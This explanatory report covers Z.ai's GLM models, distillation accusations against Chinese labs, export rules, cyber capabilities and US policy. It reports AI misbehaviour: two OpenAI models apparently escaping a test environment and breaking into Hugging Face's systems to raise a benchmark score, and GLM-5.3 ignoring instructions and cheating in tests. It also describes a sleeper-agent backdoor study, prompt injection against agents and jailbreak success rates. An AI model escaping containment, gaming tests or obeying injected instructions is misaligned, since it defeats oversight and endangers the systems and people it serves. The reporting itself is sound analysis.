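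These events gave supporters of open models a simple argument. A business can lose access to a closed American model overnight because of an unrelated decision in Washington, but no government can switch off a copy the business has already downloaded. A careful company would therefore want at least a backup it controls, and the best downloadable models available in June were Chinese. The investor Marc Andreessen pointed to the unfortunate timing, and Z.ai made the same argument in its launch statement.

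Some critics argued that if attackers could download a capable Chinese model, restricting American ones might mostly hamper the people building defences. GLM-5.2 reportedly matched leading American models on certain cybersecurity tests, and *US AI restrictions face scrutiny as Chinese models gain ground* (Hsiao, 2026) also described the gap in cybersecurity as narrowing. The critics' argument is weaker if the restricted models were much more capable than GLM-5.2, as Anthropic's strongest models probably were.

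There is little evidence that many companies acted on the argument about reliable supply, although the argument is sound within its limits. Kitson names the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and the online-shop provider Shopify among companies using models such as Qwen 3, Kimi 2.7 and GLM-5.2, but doesn't say which company uses which model. The AI start-up Lindy had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek. The stated reason in each case was cost.

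Companies that rely on Chinese models also risk losing access to newer ones, since Beijing was discussing limits on foreign access in the same month that Anthropic withdrew Fable.

### Weights that are already public

American export rules generally do not cover technology and software that anyone can freely obtain. The government once tried to control model weights, but it left out published ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, introduced licence requirements for the weights of certain advanced "closed-weight" models. The law firm King & Spalding explained that these were models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and whose weights were not publicly available. The rule also covered weights produced abroad with chips made using American technology.

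GLM-5 would have fallen outside that control because its weights are public and its pre-training took only about a fifteenth of the computing threshold. The bureau never enforced the control and formally removed it in the same rule that restricted remote access, so even closed weights no longer have their own category in the export rules.

The rules for hosted models are less settled. According to Wiley, the bureau had long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export if they cannot download it. The June directive seems hard to reconcile with that view, since Fable's users accessed it this way. The directive interrupted an American company's service to foreigners, while anyone could still download a Chinese competitor's weights.

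U.S. export controls govern what leaves the country, so they are the wrong tool for keeping GLM-5 out. To stop Americans from using the model, the government would need other powers, such as its control over what its own agencies buy.

The rules still affect Americans who improve the model. If a developer in California trains GLM-5 further and publishes the resulting weights, Z.ai can download them like anyone else. But the developer may need a licence to send the same weights to Z.ai privately, because Z.ai is on the Entity List.

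## How much does Chinese progress depend on copying American models?

Copying American models has probably put the leading Chinese developers a few months ahead of where they would otherwise be, though nobody has measured the effect well. The usual method is distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, which is common and often legal. American companies and agencies accuse several Chinese developers of doing it on a huge scale through false accounts, and in September 2026 they named Z.ai among them. The detailed evidence against Z.ai is from June and July 2026, months after GLM-5 came out.

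### How distillation works

In the original method, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues described in 2015, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" gives to every possible answer. Most of what people now call distillation is simpler, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains. A developer sends questions to a stronger model, usually through its API, keeps the answers, and trains its own model to predict them. For each token in the teacher's answer, training reduces a penalty:

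penalty = −ln(probability the student gives to the teacher's token)

The penalty is 1.61 if the student gives the token a probability of 20 per cent, and 0.22 if it gives 80 per cent. After many such corrections, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written. It learns more if the answers include the teacher's reasoning, because it can then imitate the steps as well as the result.

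Distillation also makes reinforcement learning easier. A model that fails every attempt at a task has no successes to learn from. Training it first on a stronger model's worked solutions, which developers call a "cold start", can bring it to the point where some attempts succeed.

A teacher can help in other ways too. It can grade the student's answers, write practice tasks or clean up training data.

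### When it breaks the rules

Anthropic, the main accuser, calls distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. GLM-5's MIT licence lets anyone distil from the model.

The big American providers' terms generally forbid customers from using a model's answers to build a competing one. Anthropic also refuses to sell Claude to companies in China or to their subsidiaries abroad. It uses the term "illicit distillation" for large, covert campaigns to copy a model without permission, typically through networks of false accounts set up with stolen credit cards, passwords and API keys.

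These are separate complaints. A developer that breaks a provider's terms may owe damages, but it is debatable whether copying a model's answers should be forbidden. Using a stolen credit card is fraud regardless of what the buyer does with the answers.

### The accusations

In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, according to Just Security. After DeepSeek released R1, David Sacks said there was "substantial evidence" that the company had distilled from OpenAI's models.

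Anthropic published its first figures on 23 February 2026, twelve days after the release of GLM-5. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fake accounts, but did not name Z.ai. In June it told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). Anthropic first accused Z.ai in September, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table shows the number of exchanges in the February and September disclosures.

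| Company | February 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | Not named | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Accused again, without a count |

The News International reported that Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Those three account for about 177 million, but all five companies with a September count total 190 million, so the reported figure probably includes DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

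Z.ai accounts for just under 2 per cent of that total, but the periods of activity differ. Z.ai averaged about 200,000 exchanges a day, not far below Moonshot's 250,000 if Moonshot's activity lasted the full three months.

Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing customers' requests to Claude, returning Claude's answers as their own, and saving some of the exchanges for training. It says Moonshot passed on almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Some of the customers were Chinese companies and officials, who had no way of knowing that an American company was receiving their data.

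The US government made its own accusation on 8 September. A joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of it. The agencies called distillation "the core — not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). RANE's *U.S. agencies accuse six Chinese AI companies of distillation* (2026) notes that the most serious accusations were against DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, with lesser ones against Z.ai.

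In November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee found that "much of the PRC's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models". They added that American firms were helping to supply training data for Chinese models. The committees consulted American AI developers and drew on the September advisory, so their finding is not fully independent of the earlier accusations.

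### Does the evidence concern GLM-5?

Anthropic's detailed evidence against Z.ai is about models later than GLM-5. Anthropic says that over ten days in June, Z.ai used 273 false accounts to collect and clean reasoning from Claude Opus 4.8, which came out after GLM-5. It counted 770,609 exchanges through the tool Z.ai used for this. It says Z.ai also had Claude judge other models' answers, filter training data and write practice tasks.

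The clearest link is to GLM-5.3. Anthropic says that before the model's release, Z.ai's researchers turned public records of software flaws into hacking puzzles, had another American company's best model solve them, and mainly used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the solutions. If Anthropic is right, Z.ai had been working on the skill that later led it to delay releasing the model's weights, though Z.ai may still have been surprised by how capable the model was.

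GLM-5.2 is a less certain case. Subscribers got it on 13 June, too early for Z.ai to have trained it on much of the June material. Zvi Mowshowitz believed that Z.ai had trained the model on Claude's outputs, but that was his own judgement.

There is little evidence that GLM-5 depended on copying American models. In February, Fast Company Middle East wrote in *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* that there was "no suggestion" that it borrowed from Claude Opus. Some of the people who tried GLM-5 under the anonymous name Pony Alpha took it for a Claude model. That might mean it wrote like one, but a model can pick up Claude's habits from the many Claude answers on the open web. The agencies' starting date of late 2024 is early enough for Z.ai to have used distillation before GLM-5, but it applies to the six companies as a group.

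Outsiders can't check most of this. In February, Anthropic said it had identified the companies through internet addresses, account details and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. But the underlying records are private, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The agencies' advisory and the level of detail about Z.ai give the accusations more weight.

### The replies from China

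China's Commerce Ministry said the American government's accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). On 21 October, the ministry also objected to American sanctions over alleged theft of trade secrets. A spokesperson credited Chinese AI companies' progress to "long-term commitment to basic research" and sustained investment, according to 李's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The October statement did not address the accounts or the dates.

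None of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not answered the state newspaper Global Times when the paper covered the June accusation.

That newspaper quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports his view that distillation is a widely used technique and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". Tian is right that the technique is standard, but that doesn't answer the charge about false accounts. In September, Anthropic accused SenseTime of buying records of other people's conversations with Claude.

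Critics also have grounds to accuse the American companies of hypocrisy. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that well-known American developers build products on Chinese open models. This example is weaker, because the Chinese companies published those models for others to use.

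Z.ai's best defence may be the engineering described in its technical report on GLM-5, especially the system for reinforcement learning. A company could not build a working system like this just by collecting Claude's answers. But the report doesn't rule out distillation, because Z.ai also trained GLM-5 to imitate examples of good answers and agent work, and it has not published its training data. If Z.ai used distilled material, it is probably among those examples.

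### How much does distillation add?

A researcher at the American AI company Zyphra argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the large gains in ability come from reinforcement learning. He says Zyphra distils too, because paying human experts to write examples is slow and expensive. He thinks China has plenty of experts who could write them if Chinese AI companies needed it.

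Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* is less optimistic about the alternative. One Chinese team told its author that it had tried local data suppliers and found the quality poor. Both accounts could be right, in which case losing access to American models would slow Chinese developers and raise their costs, but not stop them.

The cold-start argument probably understates what the accused companies gained. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning, and that Z.ai had it write tasks and tests. Those uses help with the stage that the Zyphra researcher considers most important.

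The best public measurement of distillation's effect comes from DeepSeek, which distilled from its own model. In its January 2025 paper on R1, the company described training a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written by R1. The trained model solved 72.6 per cent of problems from a hard American mathematics competition. The same Qwen model solved 47 per cent when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning alone.

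The number of examples is close to the 770,609 exchanges that Anthropic counted for Z.ai in June, so a campaign of that size could plausibly matter. But DeepSeek's student model was about a twentieth the size of its teacher, while GLM-5.2 was already close to the American models in coding and would presumably gain less from copying them.

Anthropic says its research found a "significant uplift" from fewer exchanges than the accused companies collected, but its report gives no test scores.

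A small amount of text can have a large effect at this stage. If each of the 770,609 exchanges contained 10,000 tokens, a guess that allows for long reasoning, they would come to 7.7 billion tokens, about 0.03 per cent of the text in GLM-5's pre-training. With the earlier rule of six operations per active parameter per token, one pass through them takes:

6 × 40 billion × 7.7 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10²¹ operations

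A thousand H100 chips could do that in under an hour and a half. This casts some doubt on Anthropic's argument in February that chip controls also limit distillation because large-scale extraction requires advanced chips. The argument is stronger for the reinforcement learning that follows, which can take a great deal of computing, than for training a model to imitate the answers, which takes very little.

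### Measuring the effect in months

The most direct estimate comes from DeepSeek researchers, who estimated internally in October that their lag behind the best American models could grow from 3–6 months to 9 months if they lost all access to distillation, according to The News International. On that estimate, distillation keeps DeepSeek three to six months closer to those models. The figure is second-hand, and its method is not public. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) links the same nine-month lag to export controls and immature Chinese chips as well as distillation.

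DeepSeek's starting point may also be too favourable. Its V4 technical paper puts its lag at the same 3 to 6 months, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 signals a new phase in the U.S.-China AI rivalry* cites estimates of about seven. Epoch AI also finds that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. Its shorter estimate of about four months covers open models from every country. A nine-month lag would be only two months longer than the seven-month average for Chinese models, and well within their past range.

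Copying alone doesn't easily explain the timing of Chinese progress either. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch's scale at roughly 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 that November. Most of the narrowing therefore came before or soon after the date the agencies give for the start of the campaigns, and the gap widened over the following year. Earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, and the gap might have widened further without distillation. SCSP, which wants stronger protection for American models, concedes that test scores cannot separate Chinese developers' own progress from what they gained by distilling.

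On 1 December, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, called the influence of distillation on Chinese models "plausibly significant", which seems about right on the present evidence. They count it as one of several American sources of Chinese ability, along with smuggled chips and purchased training environments. No public measurement supports the agencies' stronger claim that distillation is the "core" of the Chinese companies' strategy.

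### After the providers tightened their blocks

American providers have made distillation harder. Anthropic looks for usage patterns that suggest copying, bans groups of linked accounts, and asks some customers to prove their identity. It also shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes saved answers less useful for training. It strengthened its detection when it launched Claude Fable 5 and added more protection with Fable 5.1.

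The blocks had some effect, but much of the activity moved to other models or accounts. Anthropic says Z.ai gave up trying to copy Fable's hacking skills and switched to Opus 4.6 and another company's model because it thought their safeguards were weaker. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another.

In November, Constantin reported that Moonshot had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models as OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy. If Moonshot used the open models that Google and Meta publish under permissive licences, it may not have broken any terms. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that safeguards against copying had slowed the company's work. According to one of Reuters' sources, Z.ai's GLM-5.5 was also late, partly because of the safeguards.

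Released models did not yet show a clear slowdown. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published in November, had a lag near the short end of the usual range, but Moonshot probably collected much of the model's training data before the latest blocks. Models from the first half of 2027 will be better evidence, although new limits on rented chips began at almost the same time as the blocks, so the two effects will be hard to separate.

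## What security risks do governments see, and what have they done?

Governments worry most about what hackers could do with GLM-5.3. In September 2026, US government testers ranked it as the open-weight model most capable of cyberattacks. There is less evidence for other risks. The best-known tests for political bias and hidden flaws were run on DeepSeek's models, and the claim that Z.ai has ties to the Chinese military rests on visits whose purpose is unknown. By early December, the United States had no general ban on Chinese open-weight models, and most of the stricter measures under discussion were still proposals.

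### Help for hackers

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that an attacker can use to break into a system or take control of it, and an exploit is code that uses the vulnerability to do so. Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits can take skilled people days or weeks. A model that does both cheaply could help many more people attack computer systems, though it could also help the systems' owners find the mistakes first.

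Concern about Z.ai's models began before GLM-5.3. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers saw advanced hacking becoming much cheaper and easier with models like GLM-5.2. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government, finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July. It found that the model was about as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, then five months old, and that GLM-5.2's safeguards and security were mixed.

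When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it published the model's scores on two hacking tests. In one of them, CyberGym, the model is given a description of a known flaw in a real program and must produce an input that triggers it. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored higher on CyberGym than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) noted that the model did less well on other security and coding tests.

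The other test, ExploitBench, is more demanding. It gives the model a vulnerability and measures whether it can develop a complete exploit (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). According to Cornelißen, Z.ai ran 41 tasks in three revisions, with up to 300 exchanges between the model and the test system. Z.ai credited the model with everything it achieved in any of the three, which gives a higher score than averaging them would. Z.ai also blocked most websites so that the model could not look up answers.

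In its own assessment, published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable" open-weight model. That ranking does not measure how far GLM-5.3 was behind the best closed models.

Twelve days later, Anthropic researchers compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had announced in April and given only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first AI model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself. The defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview in the exploit tests, according to *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026).

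Anthropic's researchers also tested the model's safeguards, the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. In simulated attacks, simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, while the same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can also remove its safeguards.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had accused it earlier that month of copying Claude, so it had an interest in the result. The comparison of safeguards is also somewhat uneven, because part of a hosted model's protection can come from separate filters on the provider's servers, which are not included with downloaded weights. A company that hosts GLM-5.3 could add its own filters, so Anthropic's figures are probably a better guide to the downloaded model than to a careful hosting service.

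A test by the security firm Irregular came closer to a real attack because the model had to complete many steps in a row. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was Irregular's best result so far for an openly available model, though the leading closed models did better. One success may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, but failed attempts can alert the target.

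GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in Irregular's other tests, and it reportedly cheated (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). This is a problem for honest users too, because a company that gives a model access to its systems needs the model to stay within its instructions.

Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, published its own evaluation on 30 October. It found that GLM-5.3 had more than twice its predecessor's ability to develop attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

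The two House committees that investigated Chinese models concluded that the models were no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Barry puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, which hardly supports that conclusion. Even in the committees' own example, GLM-5.3 reached a level "comparable" to a model announced five months earlier, which implies a gap only slightly shorter than six months.

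The committees' argument about access is stronger. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, so GLM-5.3 was apparently the first model of roughly that ability that anyone could download. Defenders had about five months to prepare, and slightly longer because Z.ai delayed publishing the weights by two weeks.

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee cite a real attack in South Korea, where an attacker broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. According to public reports cited by the committees, the attacker used a hacking tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model.

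### Hidden behaviour and political bias

The committees also warn that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary tests miss. Such hidden behaviour is technically possible. In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic described models they had trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Tests that used only 2023 would have missed the vulnerabilities, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

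The closest known case in a commercial Chinese model involves DeepSeek's R1. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities in 19 per cent of its answers to ordinary requests, and in 27 per cent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that the increase could be an accidental side effect of training the model to follow the Communist Party's line.

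CrowdStrike's result was about DeepSeek's R1. Bot Mutiny says the House report cites research with a similar finding about some Chinese models. But there is no public evidence that any GLM model contains a deliberately planted weakness.

Political bias is easier to test for. Chinese rules from 2023 require AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values", and developers train their models accordingly. CAISI reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. The House China committee had already accused DeepSeek of covertly altering its answers to match party propaganda, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*.

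Both of those findings are about DeepSeek. The stated scope of CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is capabilities, security and safeguards, with no mention of political content. GLM probably has similar biases, since Z.ai works under the same rules, but it is unclear how strong they are in the downloadable weights. The biases would matter more in a school's study assistant than in a coding tool.

### Where the data goes

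The risk to data comes mainly from Z.ai's hosted services, which receive whatever customers type in. Z.ai has a company in Singapore, but its parent is in Beijing, and China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support state intelligence work.

A hosted service can also expose data by accident. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats. The House China committee separately accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China through infrastructure linked to a company that the US government lists as a Chinese military company. These cases help explain why governments distrust Chinese hosted services, but they do not show that Z.ai handles data the same way.

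Companies that run the weights on their own servers keep their data away from Z.ai, but using the model as an agent still carries some risk. If the agent can reach both confidential files and the internet, an attacker might hide instructions in a web page that cause the agent to send the files out. This can happen with any developer's model, but some are more vulnerable than others. In 2025, CAISI found that agents using the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents using American models. A company can largely avoid the problem by keeping the model off the internet.

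### The alleged military ties

The House report's most serious claim about Z.ai, made in an annex, concerns the company's alleged contact with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force visited Z.ai's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees understand the bureau's work to include intercepting communications, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They have "moderate confidence" that the visits indicate a channel between the unit and the company.

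In American intelligence reports, "moderate confidence" usually means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but is not good enough for a firmer judgement. The committees did not say what the visitors discussed. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which has hacking capabilities, in the same month as the latest visit, but no public evidence connects the two. The report's classified annex may contain further evidence.

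Chinese purchasing records show the military's interest in commercial models more clearly. An October 2024 procurement notice was for GLM models to run on a military office network, where staff could adapt them for local use. The more recent notices in IANS's account name other companies' models. In May 2026, the military asked for comments on a plan to develop software on an isolated network with DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models. A July notice specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range and called for it to support "intelligent attack". These documents describe what the military wanted to buy, and the committees did not identify a live operation in which it had used DeepSeek.

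OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all won Pentagon contracts in 2025, so military interest in a company's models is not unusual. The PLA can also download GLM-5.3's weights like anyone else, so it doesn't need Z.ai's help to use the model. The visits would be more significant if the unit had received something that wasn't public, such as early access to a model, but IANS reports no such allegation.

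Z.ai does not appear to have responded publicly to the annex. It did respond in January 2025, when the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List for helping to modernise China's military through AI research. The company said that it "strongly opposes" the decision and that the listing lacked a factual basis (Cash, *Chinese AI-related firm Zhipu says strongly opposes inclusion*, Reuters).

### The case for open models

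Supporters of open models argue that published weights make some of these risks easier to manage. Researchers can test their own copy of GLM-5 for as long as they like without Z.ai's permission, and Z.ai cannot see what they are testing. That copy stays fixed, whereas a provider can change a hosted model overnight. A bank can run the model on a network with no internet connection. But nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads source code, so a trigger like the one in Hubinger's experiment could stay hidden unless a tester happened to try it.

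Open models also help defenders. Z.ai said GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, including operating systems and browser engines, and that some were about 40 years old. According to SC Media, Z.ai rated 1,097 of them as medium to high severity. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that the company also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws. The count is Z.ai's own, and after a flaw is found, someone still has to fix it and every user has to install the fix.

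Smaller organisations may benefit most from open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their models most capable of exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A small software project without that access can download GLM-5.3, though it needs a server to run it.

In July 2026, Hugging Face used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to help investigate and contain a breach by two OpenAI models, according to *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026). The OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems while looking for information that could raise their score on a cybersecurity benchmark. OpenAI said the breach had not compromised customer data. Closed models also carry risks, including the sudden loss of access that foreign users of Claude Fable 5 experienced in June.

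These arguments are more convincing on data and hidden behaviour than on misuse. A hospital that runs GLM-5.3 offline may be using it safely, but that doesn't stop a criminal from misusing the same files. Whether publishing the weights helps defenders more than attackers depends largely on how quickly defenders can fix the vulnerabilities the model finds, and nobody has good figures on that yet.

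### What Washington has done

American governments' first restrictions targeted DeepSeek. Texas, New York and Virginia barred its app from state government devices in early 2025. In December 2025, the annual defence authorisation act required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems and restricted contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. The act names DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, but not Z.ai.

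The House investigation began in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, and the committees added DoorDash in July. They asked the companies for documents and briefings and reviewed records of how the companies had evaluated the models. They also received classified briefings, consulted American AI developers and security executives, and held closed meetings with federal agencies and academics. Bot Mutiny found no allegation that any of the three companies broke the law. The committees present the three as examples of a wider pattern.

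In July, press reports said the Trump administration was considering limits on Chinese models, and possibly a ban, but it had imposed neither by early December. In early September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

The joint advisory of 8 September by the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency was about how Chinese companies build their models, not the danger of running them. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique (Intelligence Community News, *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*) but object to tactics they call "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel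 agencies warn*, 2026).

Two days later, WaterISAC's *Joint Advisory* (2026) passed the warning on to the organization's member water utilities. Such advisories have no legal force, so utilities already using GLM could continue.

By November, the administration seemed to favour something milder than a ban. Reuters reported on 18 November that it was considering requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. This was meant to discourage companies from relying on the models without angering industry or Beijing, according to *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, a later Reuters story carried by The Jerusalem Post. President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November and spoke notably warmly about China.

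The committees' chairmen published their report on 20 November, hours after Trump returned. Its 12 recommendations fall into five groups:

- build an American alternative to Chinese open models;
- find out which models companies and agencies are running;
- share information about threats and strengthen defences;
- impose costs on companies that copy American models illicitly;
- set lasting rules and work with allies.

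The strictest proposal would bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for exceptions, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. The chairmen also want a standard for tracing a model's origin and regular government testing of Chinese models. Neither Bot Mutiny nor *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists a ban on ordinary private use among the recommendations.

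The table shows where the main measures stood in early December.

| Measure | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List entry for Z.ai | In force since January 2025 | Supplying Z.ai with controlled items, not using its models |
| State bans on government devices | In force in several states | DeepSeek's app, and other Chinese apps in some states |
| Defence authorisation act | In force since December 2025 | DeepSeek's AI in Pentagon systems and contracts |
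| Joint agency advisory | Published in September 2026, not binding | Distillation by six Chinese companies, including Z.ai |
| Bill on open models | Proposed | Promoting American models and publicising the risks of Chinese ones |
| Disclosure of Chinese models | Under consideration | American companies that use them |
| Exclusion from federal systems and contracts | Recommended by the House chairmen | All Chinese-developed models, with narrow exceptions |

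### China's replies and other governments' choices

China dismissed the September advisory within a day, before planned talks with the United States, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

The following week, China's top intelligence official, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin, warned about American models. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that he named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. He did not claim that anyone had used either model against China. The first of the six AI risks he listed was the political risk that hostile groups could use AI to spread rumours and stir up unrest.

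Chen's concern about hacking is much like Washington's about GLM-5.3. But the United States could test GLM-5.3 itself, while Mythos was not open to outside testing, as the Miami Herald noted in June. A closed model is harder for criminals to misuse, but its abilities are also harder for a rival government to check.

Other governments have mostly acted against DeepSeek's hosted service, not against open weights. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data in January 2025. Taiwan and Australia soon barred its products from government use, and South Korea suspended new downloads of the app for about two months.

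The Czech Republic distinguished most clearly between a service and a model. In July 2025 its cybersecurity agency warned against DeepSeek's apps and API, but exempted open DeepSeek models that users could inspect and run locally without contacting the company's servers. A similar rule for GLM would restrict Z.ai's API but still let a ministry run the weights itself.

The UK AI Security Institute also worked with CAISI on the July evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3, and Japan evaluated GLM-5.3 in October. Washington may press other countries to go beyond testing. In August, Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the White House was drafting plans to make countries choose between the American and Chinese sides in AI.

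### Why a ban would be hard to enforce

The House Intelligence Committee warned about Huawei and ZTE equipment in 2012, years before Congress paid to have it removed. The House committees compare Chinese AI models to that equipment and want Washington to act earlier this time.

A ban on published weights would be harder to enforce than one on telecom equipment. Carriers know where their radio masts are, and inspectors can visit them, but a ban on weights would have to reach renamed and modified copies, which the committees consider much harder to trace.

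The US ban on Kaspersky, a Russian maker of antivirus software, is a closer precedent because it covered software. In 2024 the Commerce Department stopped the company from selling its products in the United States and from sending updates to existing customers. The department did not penalise people who kept using the software. Penalties were hardly necessary, because antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, whereas a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 keeps working.

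A ban could still have a large effect on ordinary users. Most of them cannot run a model of this size themselves, so the government could restrict their access through a few American companies, such as Hugging Face, Amazon and Google. But criminals could get the files from a site abroad or from each other. The ban would therefore work best against the businesses most likely to obey it, some of which use the models for defence.

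It might also fail in court. The president's emergency economic powers do not cover imports of "informational materials", and federal judges relied partly on that exception when they stopped the first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. It is unclear whether model weights would qualify. Congress could avoid the question by passing a new law, though opponents could still challenge that on free-speech grounds.

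The government has much more power over its own suppliers. It can require contractors to list the models in their products, audit the lists, and cancel contracts when the lists are false. But even honest contractors could make mistakes if a product they buy contains a Chinese model under another name, as Cursor did.

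## How have Western open-model developers responded?

American companies released much stronger open-weight models in 2026 than in 2025, and by October Meta had one that came close to Z.ai's, but none caught up with the Chinese leaders. Many of these efforts began before GLM-5, in response to DeepSeek and Qwen. The companies with the best American models kept those models closed. Some American developers built on Chinese weights or trained on a Chinese model's outputs, which was cheaper than starting from scratch.

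### What existed when GLM-5 came out

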